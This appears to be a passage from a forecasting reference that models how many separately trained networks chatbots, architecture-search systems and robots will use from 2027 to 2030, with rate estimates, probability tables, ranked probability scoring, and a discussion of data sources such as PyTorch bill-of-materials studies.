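Suppose a system has four extras at the end of 2026, with m = 0.3 and a = 0.6. Each extra has a 26% chance of disappearing within a year (1 − e^(−0.3)), and the balance point is 0.6/0.3 = 2 extras. Including the main network, the expected total falls from 5 to about 4.5, 4.1, 3.8 and 3.6 at the ends of 2027 to 2030. It approaches 3 without falling below it. Under this model, steady absorption doesn't lead to a single network as long as developers keep adding extras.

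A forecast also needs the chance of each possible count. Each original extra survives for *t* years with probability e^(−mt), so the number of survivors has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N₀ tosses of a biased coin. The number of newer extras still in use has a Poisson distribution, which is standard for independent events that happen at a steady rate. Its mean is (a/m)(1 − e^(−mt)).

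By the end of 2030, each of the four original extras has a 30% chance of still being there. On average, 1.2 of them remain, alongside 1.4 newer ones. The chance that only the main network is left is the chance that all four have gone times the chance that nothing has replaced them:

0.70⁴ × e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.24 × 0.25 ≈ 6%.

Adding up the other combinations in the same way gives a median total of 3 networks and an 80% interval of 2 to 6.

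### Estimating the rates

The histories of chatbots, architecture search and robots contain only a few arrivals and losses each, so any rates based on them are rough.

ChatGPT's text service has the clearest history among chatbots. The estimate treats its main model and one safety classifier as permanent. In August 2025, OpenAI added a reasoning model, a router and two smaller fallback models. By late 2026, only one of these four networks, a fallback model, remained. Four arrivals in about four years give a = 1.0. The four networks were in use for a combined total of about 4.3 years, and three were removed, so m = 3/4.3 ≈ 0.7.

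A search in which one network designs another needs at least two networks, so both are permanent here. Beyond those, AlphaEvolve had at least one extra, ASI-Arch two, Karpathy's autoresearch none, the three agents on two Claude models one, and the team of 16 none, for an average of 0.8. The extras had about 2.7 years of combined use since AlphaEvolve, and two disappeared between ASI-Arch and the team of 16, so *m* is about 0.75. For the balance point to equal the average, *a* has to be 0.6. The two extras counted as lost reflect differences between research groups, since nobody removed a network from ASI-Arch to make the later system.

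Module counts can be tracked over time for four robot developers. Google went from at least three networks in SayCan to one in RT‑2, then back to at least two in Gemini Robotics 1.5. NVIDIA and Figure each went from one to two, and Physical Intelligence went from two to one. Together, they added three networks in about 7.5 years of combined company history, or 0.4 a year, and dropped three in about 5.4 years of combined use, or 0.56 a year. Some additions are probably missing because the newest counts are minimums, so both rates are rounded to 0.5.

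| Domain | Permanent networks | Extras at the end of 2026 | m | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Architecture search | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Robots | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The starting count for chatbots comes from ChatGPT with GPT‑6 Sol, a fallback model and one assumed safety classifier, because the totals for the newest chatbots are unknown.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

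The rates are based on so few events that they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The forecasts therefore combine three versions of the model, with weights chosen by judgement. The version that uses the rates in the table gets 60%. A version in which absorption dominates, with *m* doubled and *a* halved, gets 20%, and a version in which addition dominates, with *m* halved and *a* doubled, gets the other 20%.

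The following medians and 80% intervals are this reference's own estimates, not published forecasts. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, but under the model the count has roughly a 90% to 95% chance of falling inside them, because the number of networks in a system must be a whole number.

| Domain | End of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 3 | 3 (2–5) | 3 (2–6) | 3 (2–6) | 3 (2–7) |
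| Architecture search | 2 | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–5) |
| Robots | 2 | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) |

The medians hardly change, but the intervals widen. The median for architecture search rises from 2 to 3 because of a small shift in the forecast, with the chance of exactly two networks falling from 52% in 2028 to 48% in 2029.

The three versions of the model give quite different expected totals for the end of 2030:

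| Domain | Absorption dominates | Estimated rates | Addition dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Architecture search | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Robots | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

If absorption dominates, robots come close to using a single network, while a typical chatbot keeps its main model and a safety check. If addition dominates, chatbots change most, perhaps because companies use separate small models to cut costs, improve safety and handle particular kinds of request.

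Scoring the forecast later requires the whole distribution. For the end of 2030, the chances in per cent are:

| Number of networks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 0 | 29 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Architecture search | 0 | 46 | 29 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Robots | 38 | 30 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

For robots, a single network is the most likely outcome, although the median is 2. The zero probabilities are too confident because they follow from treating two networks as permanent. A careful forecaster would move two or three percentage points into each of those outcomes.

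A simpler method would be to extend the past trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* recommends this as the baseline for the inputs to AI development, unless there is an obvious reason for growth to stop. It works fairly well for the computing power used in training, which had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Module counts have no such steady trend. ChatGPT's text service gained four networks and then lost three within about a year, so extending the rise or the fall alone would have given a badly wrong forecast.

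Growth in computing power could also push the count either way. It should help single networks pass the crossover point on today's tasks, which raises *m*, but it brings harder tasks within reach, which raises *a*. Epoch's main reasons for expecting a break in its trends could affect module counts too. Regulators might require independent safety checks, and a chip shortage might push companies towards routers and small, cheap models. Both would add networks. Automated AI research could speed up both absorption and arrival, so that counts change more often but don't move far in either direction.

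### Sudden redesigns, secrecy and changes of leader

The model assumes that networks come and go independently, but ChatGPT's four extra networks arrived in one release, and three of them disappeared as part of a single plan. In the worked example, each of the four original extras has a 30% chance of surviving to the end of 2030. If either all four survive or none do, the expected number of survivors remains 1.2, but the chance that none survives rises from 24% to 70%. Forecast intervals should therefore be wider than the model's, especially for a company that rebuilds its whole product at once.

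In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using citations to measure how uneven AI progress is, and said that an unusually lumpy pattern could change his mind about how AI will develop. Citations might show whether a few big ideas account for an unusual share of progress, but they wouldn't show when a company plans to merge two models, which is often a commercial decision.

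The nearly constant medians are risky because, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, predicting no change does well only until something changes. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, people who predict about 0% will usually have the better record until it happens. Redesigns are much more common than that. If a leading system has a 20% chance of a major redesign each year, "no change" is the best guess for any single year, but the chance of four years without one is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

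Changes in what companies disclose can also distort the counts. If a company with a documented count of 3 has mentioned its safety classifiers only vaguely, and then publishes a fuller system card that lists three of them, its count rises to 5 even though the product hasn't changed. To distinguish new networks from new disclosures, the judges could record when each network entered service, if known, and when the company disclosed it. A company might also disclose less as competition grows, which would lower its count for reasons unrelated to end-to-end training.

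The count can also change because a different company takes the lead. Suppose three companies have systems with one, two and three networks, their designs never change, and each company is equally likely to lead in any year. The best system's count would then change in two years out of three, on average. The judges could reduce this noise by also reporting the median count for the top three companies.

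Choosing which companies to include is also hard. Sempere's group defined a leading lab as one whose largest training run in the previous two years was at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. Unlike a fixed list, this definition lets newcomers qualify, but it works only if someone keeps publishing estimates of training runs. For vague concepts, Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. Here, the questions could cover the leader's network count, the median count among the top three, and the number of designed interfaces. This takes more work, and Sempere admits that similar questions can be dull to forecast.

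### Scoring a forecast of a count

A scoring method should reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, and it should treat a near miss as better than a wild one. The ranked probability score does both. For counts, it is

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))²,

where F(k) is the forecast probability that the count is *k* or less, O(k) is 1 if the actual count was *k* or less and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every possible *k*. Lower scores are better. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) gives a version for a fixed list of ordered outcomes, which divides the sum by the number of cut-off points.

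Suppose Ana gives a robot a 20% chance of having one network, 50% for two and 30% for three. Her cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. If the answer is three, the values of O are 0, 0 and 1, and her score is

0.2² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.53.

If the answer is two, she scores 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and if it is one, 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73.

Ben says he is certain that the answer is two. He scores 0 if he is right and 1 otherwise. If Ana's probabilities are correct, her average score is 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.37, while Ben's is 0.5. Ben's false certainty makes his average score worse, even though he beats Ana whenever the answer is two. This score is proper, which means that a forecast matching the true distribution does at least as well on average as any other, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains.

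*Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) writes the same score in a more intuitive form:

RPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where *y* is the actual count, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first part measures how far the forecast is from the answer, and the second gives credit for admitting uncertainty. If the answer is three, Ana's forecast is off by 0.9 networks on average, and the credit is 0.37, which gives 0.53 again. A certain forecast gets no credit, so its score is just its error: Ben would score 2 if the robot had four networks.

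The main alternative, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual count. Suppose the actual count is three networks, and two forecasters each gave that a 10% chance. The first put the remaining 90% on two networks, and the second put it on seven. Their logarithmic scores are equal, but their ranked probability scores are 0.81 and 3.24. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) adds that the ranked probability score is less sensitive to extreme results. That is useful here because a redesign could produce a count to which the model gave almost no probability. A forecaster who gave such a count no chance would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which would outweigh all the others.

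The natural opponent for the forecasts above is someone who predicts no change with certainty. For robots at the end of 2030, the scores would be:

| Actual count | Forecast above | Certain of no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 2 |

The model does better unless the count is exactly 2. Three domains over four years will give only 12 scores, and scores from successive years will often be similar because the same system may still lead. That is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, but it may be enough to identify a very bad forecast.

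### Better data on AI architectures

Better estimates of *m* and *a* would require a record of many more systems. Robin Hanson's *AI Architecture* proposes a related project in which researchers would first assign a prior probability to every possible AI architecture, before seeing which ones work. Each time a notable system appeared, they would record the prior probability of its design and other facts about it. The resulting dataset could help forecast how fast architectures change and whether they change steadily or in jumps.

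Hanson doesn't say how to set the prior. One option is to halve a design's probability for each yes-or-no choice needed to describe it. A design that takes 110 choices would then be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable than one that takes 100. Five different networks with custom connections would usually take longer to describe than one repeated block, so the record would capture some of the trend in modularity. But the description length depends on the vocabulary. "Transformer" would be a single word in a vocabulary written today but would need a long specification in one written in 2010, so the researchers would have to fix the vocabulary before they started.

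Hanson also suggests tracking a prior over parameter settings. A reader objected that this can't work for a network's weights, because each training run ends with different values and no weight means anything by itself. The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the proposal for architectures or to settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers.

*Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides a large dataset of network components. It covers 55,997 public software projects that use PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, and gives a bill of materials, or list of parts, for each version of each project. The average number of modules per version rose from 8.3 in 2018 to 62.6 in 2024, while the average module remained about 50 lines long.

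This huge rise in module counts shows that programmers have divided larger projects into more pieces of code, but it doesn't show that they train more networks separately. In PyTorch, a "module" is a piece of code that defines part of a network, which may be as small as one layer, so a single network trained end to end can contain hundreds of them.

Ren and colleagues' dataset also records each place where a project loads an already trained model, which is closer to the network count. There were 981 of these in 5,089 versions in 2018, and 7,753 in 17,155 versions in 2024. The average rose from 0.19 to 0.45 per version, which is some evidence that developers increasingly build on finished networks. This average isn't a count of networks in a running system, because a project may load a model only to train it further, or load several alternatives and use one. Only 7.6% of the projects load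 a trained model this way, and many developers copy a network's code instead.

Ren and colleagues' method is reliable for what it measures. In a manual check of 100 projects, it found every module and missed 2 of 83 loaded models. Researchers could extend it to record which networks a program runs together and whether their weights were last trained on a shared objective. They could then count networks properly in open-source systems, though not in the closed products that usually lead.

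For those products, the best available record is a table with one row per release, listing the two counts, their source documents and the parts that remain unknown. The histories of chatbots, architecture search and robots used here have fewer than 40 rows in total. Sempere argues that AI forecasting needs this kind of data to be collected routinely, not only when someone takes an interest, and questions to be written years ahead. A few years of regular entries would probably improve the forecasts more than a more complicated model would.
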